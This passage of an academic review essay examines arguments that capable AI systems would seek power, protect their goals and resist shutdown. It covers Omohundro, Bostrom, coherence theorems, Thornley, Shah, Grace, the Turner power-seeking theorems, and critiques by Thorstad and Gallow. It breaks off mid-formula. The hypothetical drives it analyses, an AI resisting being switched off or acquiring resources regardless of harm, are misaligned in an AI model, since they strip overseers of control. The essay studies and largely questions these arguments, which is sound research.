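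Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot, but he says it doesn't matter what goal a system has or whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers. He argues that a system pursuing any goal gains from improving itself, because the benefits last for its whole future. Once it has conflicting goals, such as playing both chess and checkers, it needs a way to weigh them, which a utility function provides. Unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, it can lose resources for nothing, as in a money pump. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but a self-improving AI can look for every weakness in itself and will have an incentive to fix them all, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. In the limit it behaves as a rational economic agent. From this he derives the "drives", by which the AI will protect its utility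 function, resist being switched off, and acquire resources without caring whom it hurts.

This is a prediction, which Omohundro applied to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all those that other speakers had discussed at the conference. He used chess as an illustration, but he was forecasting that AI systems would be utility maximizers. In one of the field's founding arguments, then, the utility maximizer was a forecast from the start, not an illustration that alignment researchers gradually came to treat as a premise. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* likewise treats the argument that Omohundro and Yudkowsky inspired as one about how future AI will behave.

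The argument does, however, shift in some smaller ways. Omohundro first says that AIs will approach rationality as far as their resources allow, then writes, "Let's now proceed on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". This changes "almost every" to "all" and treats rationality, previously the endpoint of a process, as the starting point for deriving the drives. He also moves from AIs behaving *as if* they had a utility function to AIs explicitly representing one. His reason for the second move is that a system that rewrites itself might alter a vague goal by accident, but this is a separate argument from the expected utility theorem.

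Omohundro also widens the argument's scope in the talk version of the earlier paper, Self-Aware Systems' *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where he says that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, so the discussion "actually applies to all AIs". Combined with the claim that self-improvement makes systems rational, this is nearly circular. A system that is already fairly rational might well become more so, but the argument gives much less reason to expect this of a system that doesn't consistently pursue goals.

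Omohundro's caveats included three cases in which an AI might change its utility function: when the function refers to itself, when storing part of it takes too many resources, and when adding a preference for retaliation would deter enemies. He also considered the limits of computation. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) estimates that finding the best action takes roughly $N S^N A^N$ steps for $N$ time steps, $S$ possible observations and $A$ possible actions, or $10^{21}$ steps with ten of each. So he replaced the ideal agent with a "rationally shaped" one, the system that comes as close as possible to rational action with the resources it has. He argued that such systems progress from reflexes through learning and deliberation to full rationality as their resources grow, and that sufficiently powerful ones still have the drives.

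Galilean idealizations should face this kind of test, and Omohundro reports that his conclusion passes it, but he restored only the limits on resources. In the slides of Self-Aware Systems' *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a "rational shaper" picks the machine with the highest expected utility from those that fit the constraints. The machine can be quite simple, but its designer is now a perfect maximizer. Omohundro supports this with the example of a missile-defense system. Its designers have to decide whether a cheap rocket heading for an empty field is worth two interceptors at 50,000 dollars each, and with lives at stake they will want the system to weigh such costs consistently. This is a good reason to expect utility functions in missile defense, but weaker evidence about systems whose behavior comes from training.

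The argument for one of the drives, self-preservation, can be made without a utility function or a theorem. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a player who wants good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once switched off. This argument needs a system that has a goal, understands the effect of being switched off, and acts on that understanding.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh soon examined what the forecast depended on. In *AI prediction case study 5*, they found that an AI with an ordinary goal *could*, almost certainly, develop these drives, but that the claim that it very likely *would* needed further assumptions. For example, an AI that didn't start with a utility function might see adopting one as dangerous, because it could permanently lose any value it failed to write down. They also argued that humans are evidence against the stronger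 claim, because people often don't try to become more rational. A commenter objected that someone who gives up mental sharpness for pleasure is just trading a means for an end, like someone who spends their savings on a trip to Tahiti.

Armstrong and colleagues then suggested reading Omohundro as describing simplified agents, the way supply and demand curves describe simplified people. Designers could use the model as a baseline and explain how their AI would differ from it. This reading turns a forecast into an idealization, the reverse of the suspected drift.

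### Two theses about superintelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) separated two claims that the paperclip story combines. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

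Neither of Bostrom's theses mentions expected utility. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and he allows that even a superintelligence might not be fully rational in every domain. He credits Omohundro with the idea behind the convergence thesis but rejects part of Omohundro's argument for it. A clever bookmaker can take money for certain from an agent whose beliefs violate the rules of probability, but Bostrom argues that this gives the agent no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. If the agent expects to meet no such bookmakers, or refuses to bet, it loses little by staying inconsistent and saves some effort.

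The argument for self-preservation requires only that the agent's goal extends into the future and that the agent can help achieve it by continuing to exist. Bostrom's argument for unlimited resource acquisition requires more assumptions, and applies mainly to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology, such as self-replicating space probes, that lets it expand using very few resources. He says that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find unlimited acquisition worthwhile.

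A footnote returns to the AI with a limited goal, this time making 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected-utility maximizer could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent continues as long as checking has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility. The argument depends on the agent being a maximizer, because an agent that needed only 99.9 percent confidence would check the count a few times and stop.

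### Studying agents that nobody could build

Yudkowsky later made the forecast himself, in an essay on coherence, but he also defended a different use of ideal agents, as objects of study. His defense starts with Edgar Allan Poe, who in 1836 examined the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly concluded that it had a person inside. But Poe also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and moves in chess don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly by searching every legal sequence of moves. Shannon understood what a chess machine had to do, as Poe had not, even though no computer could finish that search and it took another 47 years for Deep Blue to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match.

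Yudkowsky thought that alignment researchers were in Poe's position. Nobody could write a program that would be a safe and beneficial AI even on an impossibly large computer, and if people can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they can't solve it with less. The second claim is true, since any program that works on a real computer would also work on an infinitely fast one. But it doesn't follow that researchers should solve the unlimited version first. Engineers taught computers to recognize cats by training them on labeled photographs, without ever having to specify what makes something a picture of a cat.

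The main example of this method is the *tiling agents* problem, which is how an agent could build a successor that keeps its goals and builds its own successor in the same way. Yudkowsky compared it to firing a cannonball around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere to understand how a stable orbit is possible. The agent could simulate its successor exactly and check what it does, but the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, which makes this solution useless for studying self-improvement. He therefore added the requirement that the agent approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

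In the next version, the agents look for logical proofs that a successor's actions will be good. Löb's theorem limits what they can prove. It implies that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove, as a general principle, that whatever it proves is true. An agent can therefore trust successors that reason with a weaker system than its own, but not those that reason with the same system. Yudkowsky counted this as progress because the simplified setting had exposed a difficulty that remained even with unlimited computing power.

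He acknowledged that the method can go wrong in several ways. The exact-simulation answer had simplified away the confusing part of the problem. Researchers can also hide the confusing part in a symbol, for instance by adding a term for "the effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware" without saying how to calculate it. Since nobody can run the code, some mistakes go unnoticed for longer, and results from unrealistic settings may not carry over to real ones. He thought a paper that was very easy to write was a warning sign. Using the method doesn't commit him to the view that real AI systems will be unbounded, but it leaves the job of adding the limits back to later work.

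### The heat-engine comparison

How much later work can inherit from the ideal case depends on the kind of ideal. Some researchers compare the ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine that sets the limit on the efficiency of real ones. An engine running between a hot source at temperature $T_h$ and a cold one at $T_c$, both in kelvins, can convert at most $1 - T_c/T_h$ of the heat it absorbs into work. Between 600 and 300 kelvins, the limit is 50 percent, whatever the engine is made of. If a similar theory of rationality exists, it applies to every capable mind, including those nobody has designed yet.

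The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who was skeptical of this outlook, named it "realism about rationality" in 2018. He asked whether intelligence is like momentum, which has a simple exact formula, or like an organism's reproductive fitness, which depends on many details of its body and surroundings. Defenders of the theoretical work replied that biologists make good use of mathematical models of fitness, so a messy concept can still have a useful theory.

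Other skeptics argued that even if an ideal theory exists, researchers would have to find it, understand it in depth and apply it to machine learning before other people build powerful AI without it. They agreed with the forecast that more capable systems would be harder to exploit with money pumps, and that some utility function would probably describe what such systems do. But they doubted that the function would be simple or that the machine would choose by calculating it. They would be very surprised if someone told a powerful AI to "make paperclips" and it tried to maximize the number of paperclips at the end of the universe.

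A heat engine reaches Carnot's limit only by running infinitely slowly, and at that speed it delivers no power. Engineers who need power therefore build engines that waste some heat, and would do so no matter how good their materials were. Similarly, an AI with limited time and computation may have some inconsistencies that would take more of both to remove than they waste.

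## Coherence arguments: from a rule of good choice to a forecast about machines

Even if some inconsistencies cost more to remove than they waste, many alignment researchers have expected capable machines to remove nearly all of them. Their main reason is the coherence argument, which Omohundro used in his forecast and Yudkowsky developed in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). People who discuss it usually have something like this in mind:

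1. If an agent's choices do not fit expected-utility maximization, someone can exploit it by offering a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. Nobody will be able to exploit sufficiently capable AI systems in this way.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems will therefore act as expected-utility maximizers.
4. Expected-utility maximizers are dangerously goal-directed. For example, they will gather resources and resist shutdown.
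5. Sufficiently capable AI systems will therefore be dangerous.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, which leaves three claims to check: that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is exploitable, that capable machines won't be exploitable, and that expected-utility maximizers are dangerous. Yudkowsky asserts less of this in his essay than its reputation suggests.

### Where the norm becomes a forecast

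Most of the essay is about people. In one example, Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million, cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down $10,000 hygiene training for nurses that would save an expected 100 lives. He could have saved more people by moving the money. If no such improvement is possible, Robert must be acting as if he had a fixed price per life, leaving aside options too large for his budget. He doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts everything under $500,000 per life and rejects everything over $600,000, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

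The same reasoning works without money. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. Her strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another available strategy, in this case making no trades, is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

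Yudkowsky extends this to beliefs. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails will trade an apple for a ticket that pays 0.8 apples either way, because they value the ticket at $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 1.04$ apples.

For choices under uncertainty, he adapts the Allais paradox, using a switch with two settings. Setting A gives a certain 1 million dollars, and setting B gives a 90 percent chance of 5 million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether the person gets the selected prize or nothing. Before the toss, the choice is between a 50 percent chance of 1 million and a 45 percent chance of 5 million. Like many people, they prefer the second, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If they win the toss, the choice is between a certain million and a 90 percent chance of 5 million. Now they prefer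 the certain million, so they pay another penny to switch back. Like the simplest money pump, this only works on someone who doesn't look ahead, because a person who knew they would switch back wouldn't pay the first penny.

Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that his examples are not theorems but "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He thinks the real argument is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but he says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

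The forecast comes in the conclusion, where Yudkowsky asks what framework people should use to check their own decisions, and what an advanced machine might look like to humans "if we couldn't see it visibly running around in circles". He answers both questions with probabilities, utility functions and expected utility. The advice requires only that people dislike waste, but the forecast also requires that machines will avoid it, which Yudkowsky makes a condition of the question. He forecasts only how machines will appear to humans, by default and at least approximately. A machine might still waste resources in ways that are too hard for it to avoid, but he expects that humans wouldn't notice those either.

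He argued for the condition elsewhere, saying that strong optimization would remove any waste humans could spot. He didn't treat this part of the argument as mathematically certain, and put the probability at 75 percent that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimization.

The essay says that the theorems don't determine what an agent values, and it doesn't claim that utility maximizers are dangerous. The AI researcher Rohin Shah nevertheless thought that the essay and similar texts seemed to derive goal-directed agents from theorems. A reviewer of Shah's criticism disagreed, reading Yudkowsky as saying only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah replied that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky had made it. If an assumption gained influence here without anyone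 arguing for it, that may be partly because of how people read these texts.

### Does every other kind of agent lose something?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem says what the first premise needs. He went through the ones that people usually cite:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | It doesn't mention exploitation or loss |
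| Dutch book theorems | Someone can offer bets that lose for certain to an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It doesn't mention preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

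The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose the world is in one of two states, and an agent has three policies with these payoffs in utility:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 10 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 10 |

No single policy dominates P, but tossing a coin between Q and R does, because it gives an expected payoff of 5 in each state. P also does not maximize expected utility under any assignment of probabilities to the states, because it beats Q only if state 1 has a probability below 0.4 and beats R only if that probability is above 0.6. The theorem shows that these two failures always occur together. But the theorem applies only when each payoff is a single number, and an agent with gaps in its preferences cannot supply such numbers.

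Improving one option slightly can show whether someone has a gap or is indifferent. Someone indifferent between two pots of 10 dollars will prefer whichever pot gains another dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album probably still won't be able to if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

Thornley's case against the first premise uses an agent with such a gap. The agent prefers the egg to the egg with the loss of a dollar, but has no preference between the album and either of them. It starts with the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album. The agent might accept, since it doesn't prefer the egg. The trader then offers to swap back for a dollar, and the agent might accept that too. It would then have the egg and be a dollar poorer.

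The agent's preferences don't force it to accept both trades, however. Thornley gives it a rule that it must never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. By taking the album, the agent turned down the egg. The egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg, so the agent refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It hasn't lost anything by its own standards, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences either, because it doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

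No utility function over the three outcomes fits these preferences, since the album would need the same number as both A and A-minus.

Thornley's guarantee holds only if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming and reasons backward from them. Suppose it swaps the egg for the album, the album unexpectedly burns, and it must then choose between A-minus and nothing. Both are worse than the egg it turned down, so the rule forbids choosing either. If the agent had known about the fire, it would have kept the egg.

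### The replies to Thornley

Yudkowsky replied that he could complete the agent's preferences for it. Wherever it had no preference, he would swap its goods in whichever direction kept a money pump going. He didn't expect the agent to object, but under Thornley's rule it would. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, is incoherent, and still avoids dominated strategies. He compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that one can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. His agent does want something, since it prefers A to A-minus. This answers the comparison with the rock, but Yudkowsky was asking for more than a choice among three prizes. A worked example of a capable agent with many gaps in its preferences would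 be much more persuasive.

Agents with gaps in their preferences need not turn down free money, although some critics thought they would. An agent that can't rank an apple against a banana can still willingly trade the apple for the banana and $10,000. For some range of smaller payments it will have no preference, much as a currency dealer buys and sells at different prices.

Shah thought that Thornley was too strict about what counts as a "theorem", since every theorem has assumptions. In reply, he proved a small one. If an agent can say how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences contain no cycles. The theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. He and Thornley ultimately agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about earlier writers. Thornley thought they had made a mistake,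 while Shah thought they had left out an assumption, as people often do when they put mathematics into English. Shah would have preferred that they state a different assumption, that the AI has goals at all.

One objection did partly change Thornley's mind. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. It ends up with A, but with two cents less than if it had chosen A at the start. An agent that foresaw these trades would choose A immediately. But Thornley said he had become less sure that predictions about advanced AI should assume such foresight, and that there might therefore be reason to expect transitive preferences.

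It is also unclear how much gaps would change an agent's behavior. One commenter suggested that an agent with gaps might act as if it had rolled a die to pick a utility function before a series of choices and then followed it throughout. For example, after swapping the egg for the album, Thornley's agent acts like one that ranks the album first. Thornley accepted that an agent with one gap would be very close to an expected-utility maximizer, but thought that one with many gaps might behave quite differently. Some proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown depend on this difference.

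Bales has a different objection to the first premise. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how a system behaves, but he finds no such argument for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and won't give up B for a gamble on A that carries any risk of C. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of C, or even a 0.001 percent chance. The agent gets something for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a certain loss, though its behavior may seem foolish. An AI that treated infinite suffering as infinitely bad might well behave like this. Bales suggests either using a formal model without continuity or keeping the axiom as an acknowledged simplification.

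### Will capable machines be exploitable?

The case for the second premise is that people will put a lot of effort into making AI systems competent. Engineers will improve them, companies will drop the weaker ones, and AI systems may help to train their successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this effort should tend to remove them.

Bales doubts that competition would remove exploitability completely, since some successful institutions are exploitable. Company boards face strong competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when no member's own preferences are cyclic. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Presumably boards keep voting this way because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has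 other advantages. Intelligence doesn't guarantee consistency either. Some researchers have found that many nonhuman animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do.

Bostrom had already argued that an agent loses little by staying inconsistent if it expects not to meet anyone who would exploit it. Bales adds that an exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. If an AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. A determined adversary could also use lies or threats, which work on expected-utility maximizers too. The effort of removing inconsistencies might also be more useful elsewhere, such as in teaching the AI to understand financial markets.

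One of Bales's arguments concerns an AI that builds a successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could give the successor consistent preferences by changing one of these, for instance by making it prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the first AI would consider a waste of money because it prefers C. The first AI therefore has a reason not to remove the inconsistency, whereas Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies.

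These arguments weaken the premise rather than refute it. Bales still expects optimization to push AI systems toward being unexploitable, especially in situations that they encounter often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. A company that sells AI shopping agents will fix one that other agents can easily cheat, but it has much less reason to fix an inconsistency that nobody will find.

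### The robot that only twitches

Shah's own criticism, from 2018, was of the fourth premise. Imagine a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator, so that all it does is twitch. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action. Define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the robot would do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the robot twitches left, right, right, it gets the maximum score of 3. (If the robot's actions affect how long it runs, the utility function must also give zero for everything after a wrong move. Otherwise an agent might score more by skipping one twitch to avoid being unplugged.) The robot is therefore an expected-utility maximizer, but it doesn't gather resources or stop anyone from unplugging it.

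An AI that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would also maximize a utility function. Unlike the first machine, it would be dangerous, because it would have a reason to secure its power supply and stop people from unplugging it.

Shah also argued that the theorem cannot be the source of the danger by considering a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about gambles, so in that world the theorem would establish little more than that the AI's preferences are transitive. An AI with bad goals would presumably be just as dangerous there, and it is hard to believe that transitivity alone could make it dangerous.

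Ngo looked for a definition of coherent behavior that would avoid this problem and didn't find one. Suppose an agent pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 to go on to Berkeley, and 50 to return to San Francisco. It has wasted 150 dollars if its preferences are about where it is at each moment, but if they are about whole histories, it may prefer making the round trip to staying put and keeping the money.

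Requiring preferences to be about momentary states rules out too many preferences. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world would show whether they had succeeded. The requirement also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the traveler never returns to exactly the same state. They are older, may be sunburned, and remember the trip. To call the trip wasteful, an observer has to decide that these differences don't count. Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly a matter of judgment.

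As a repair, the researcher Wei Dai suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in the world is likely to care about the difference between them. Since nothing is likely to care about the robot's exact sequence of twitches, its behavior no longer counts as maximizing utility. This gives the prediction some content, but only by adding an assumption about what optimization processes care about.

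Yudkowsky later replied that Shah had missed the point. If training scores an AI on the outcomes it brings about, going in circles will lower its score. An AI could value going in circles for its own sake, but training would remove that preference. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on a fact about training. One commenter, who also expected powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes, wanted people to state that expectation as a separate premise and argue for it.

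The same commenter imagined a play stock market in a school, where the students don't care about fake money and just want prices to be funny numbers such as 666. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Another commenter answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded sensibly. That is plausible if at least some students want to make money, which is the kind of assumption the first commenter wanted people to state.

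### A pressure toward coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that any behavior can fit some utility function but thinks Shah's conclusion doesn't follow. Coherence could still make some kinds of behavior more likely than others. An agent whose behavior could be coherent may also have conflicting preferences.

Her example is an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then takes a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership that includes classes they can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the bot actually wants a good membership and more money for its owner, both the bot and its makers have a reason to change how it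 weighs the two. Competitors' bots that don't make this mistake will have an advantage.

Grace thinks such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that wavers between valuing a red ball at 10 blue balls and at 15 is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting one particular sequence of purchases. Once it settles, it will waste less and get more of what it wanted before. Similarly, a company that changes its chief executive every few weeks, each with a new strategy, gets less done than one that sticks to any one of those strategies.

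Grace says that this argument applies to systems that already have something like preferences, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the Allais choices. Shah thought the argument worked well for an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but that assuming such an agent means assuming goal-directedness from the start. If so, he and Grace disagree mostly about what AI systems are like to begin with. An AI that starts out wanting money, points or clicks in a muddled way has reason to pursue them more consistently, whereas the twitching robot has no reason to change.

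### Is expected utility a deep regularity?

Yudkowsky has a more general defense that doesn't depend on any single theorem. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he compares the theorems to many spotlights shining on the same structure and says that no rival to expected utility has anything like this support. In a written debate with Ngo, published in November 2021, he said that people had looked for alternatives and that utility was still the only such structure anyone knew. He thought that to see this, one had to go beyond reading the theorems, work through dozens of agents that supposedly violated expected utility, and figure out how to extract money from each one or get it to turn money down.

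Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance, since that is one reason people trust deep theories in other sciences. He also asked whether an AI might produce useful plans without wanting to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought most of the danger was already in the search for plans that work, because a plan powerful enough to change the world could do great harm no matter who carried it out. His answer shifts the argument from preferences to what it takes to solve hard problems, where Thornley's objection has much less force.

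The coherence theorems are less independent than they look. Orzack and Sober argued against Levins that models may agree because they share an assumption, and every theorem in Thornley's list that yields expected utility assumes completeness (the others are about beliefs). Agreement among the expected-utility theorems is good evidence that an agent with complete preferences should maximize expected utility, but it is little evidence about whether a capable agent would have complete preferences.

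Thornley accepts that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something very close to an expected-utility maximizer. But he rejects the claim that the theorems make an agent that starts with gaps likely to lose them. Supporters of that claim would have to show that gaps put even an agent that follows his rule at a disadvantage, or that training tends to fill them. To argue that AI systems would be dangerous, they would also have to show that training makes those systems care about outcomes in the world, over periods long enough to make resources and survival worth having.

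Shah only denies that the theorems imply danger, and has said he thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI. Anyone who wants to rely on incomplete preferences for safety has more to prove. They must show that an agent can have many gaps in its preferences, do difficult work as well as its competitors, and keep those gaps when it has the chance to rewrite itself.

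## Power-seeking theorems: from optimal policies to trained systems

Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally that a capable agent would want to survive or gain control over people, which coherence arguments don't establish. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave that claim a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They assume an agent that maximizes reward perfectly and ask what it would do under most of the *reward functions* it could have. A reward function is a rule that assigns a reward to each state.

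### Power as an average over goals

The setting is the decision process that Sutton and Barto describe, with the rewards left blank. The states and the effects of each action stay fixed, while the reward function can be anything. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

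Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the expected return of an optimal policy that starts in state $s$ when the reward function is $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4.

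An agent seeks power in this sense when it moves to states from which it could pursue many different goals. It doesn't have to want power for its own sake or take it from anyone. Seeking power also isn't always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. If the rewards are random, the second route is better two thirds of the time, because going through the state with more power would be a detour.

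### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They count how many of these rearrangements favor each of two actions. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function one starts from, at least as many rearrangements favor it as favor the other action.

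One result from Turner and colleagues compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If everything the agent could do after the second action has a counterpart after the first, then at least as many reward functions favor the first action as the second. The proof pairs reward functions by swapping the rewards of corresponding states, which turns any reward function that favors the second action into one that favors the first. The result holds for any discount rate, but it requires an exact match between the two parts, a condition that Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to satisfy.

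Their main theorem applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Temporary gains and losses don't affect that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. If one set of final situations contains a copy of another, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single final situation, and an agent that stays on can usually reach many others, so it tends to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, moving toward a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions keep thousands of final situations open. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

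### Counting outcomes

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of three others. Four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. Each outcome comes first in six of those rankings, so staying on is optimal under 18 of the 24, or three quarters.

Now suppose the designers replace the off switch with a dial that has seven off positions. Each position lights a lamp of a different color, and the agent can choose the color. There are now ten outcomes, seven of which involve shutdown, so 70 percent of rankings favor shutdown. Describing the other outcomes in more detail has the opposite effect:

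| Description | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after staying on | Rankings that favor staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One off state | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Seven lamp colors | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| One off state, ten variants of each other outcome | 1 | 30 | 97% |

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the theorems' conclusion about shutdown with an example called Dreamland. The example replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favor going there. Accepting this conclusion implies that teaching AI systems about Dreamland would remove the danger, which is hard to believe. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this means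 no longer giving equal weight to every rearrangement of rewards among states, and the original conclusion about shutdown relied on those equal weights.

The second reply seems right to me. It resembles Wei Dai's repair for the twitching robot, which was to ignore differences that nothing in the world is likely to care about. But once someone has decided which differences an AI is likely to care about, that decision largely determines the result, and the counting adds little. Omohundro's chess player avoids the problem because it has a reason to avoid being switched off however many colors the lamp has. He argues from a particular goal, though, and doesn't estimate how many goals are like it.

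### From useful to catastrophic

Even if most goals favor staying on, Thorstad thinks this is far from enough to show that AI is dangerous. He separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

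He calls his first objection to the theorem *premise shifting*. A tendency to avoid shutdown matters a great deal if an AI is already trying to disempower people, but it isn't evidence that the AI would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. Power in their sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales could seek it too.

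The Dreamland example illustrates Thorstad's objection from *threat durability*, that a serious threat shouldn't have such an easy fix. His last objection is *motivational inertness*. An agent acts on the values it has, so facts about rearrangements of those values are little help in predicting what it will do. Suppose Thorstad can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Half of the possible rankings of these options favor robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three quarters of the rankings would put a crime first, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training might have been very unlikely to end up with a rearranged version of them.

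This comparison assumes that training instills roughly the right values, which is what people worried about AI doubt. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation in which he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The answer shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about how a more capable system would act. Still, the objection to the theorem doesn't depend on this evidence, because an AI's values depend on its training, which the original theorem leaves out.

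### What random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI has random desires, but still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He gives each possible world a random score for how well it satisfies the AI's desires. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he lets the score depend on how an outcome comes about. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might therefore prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn humanity's atoms into something else.

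In a single choice between two acts, Gallow's AI is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act with many possible outcomes has an expected utility that averages many random scores, so it is seldom the best option or the worst. If the scores follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

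$$\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

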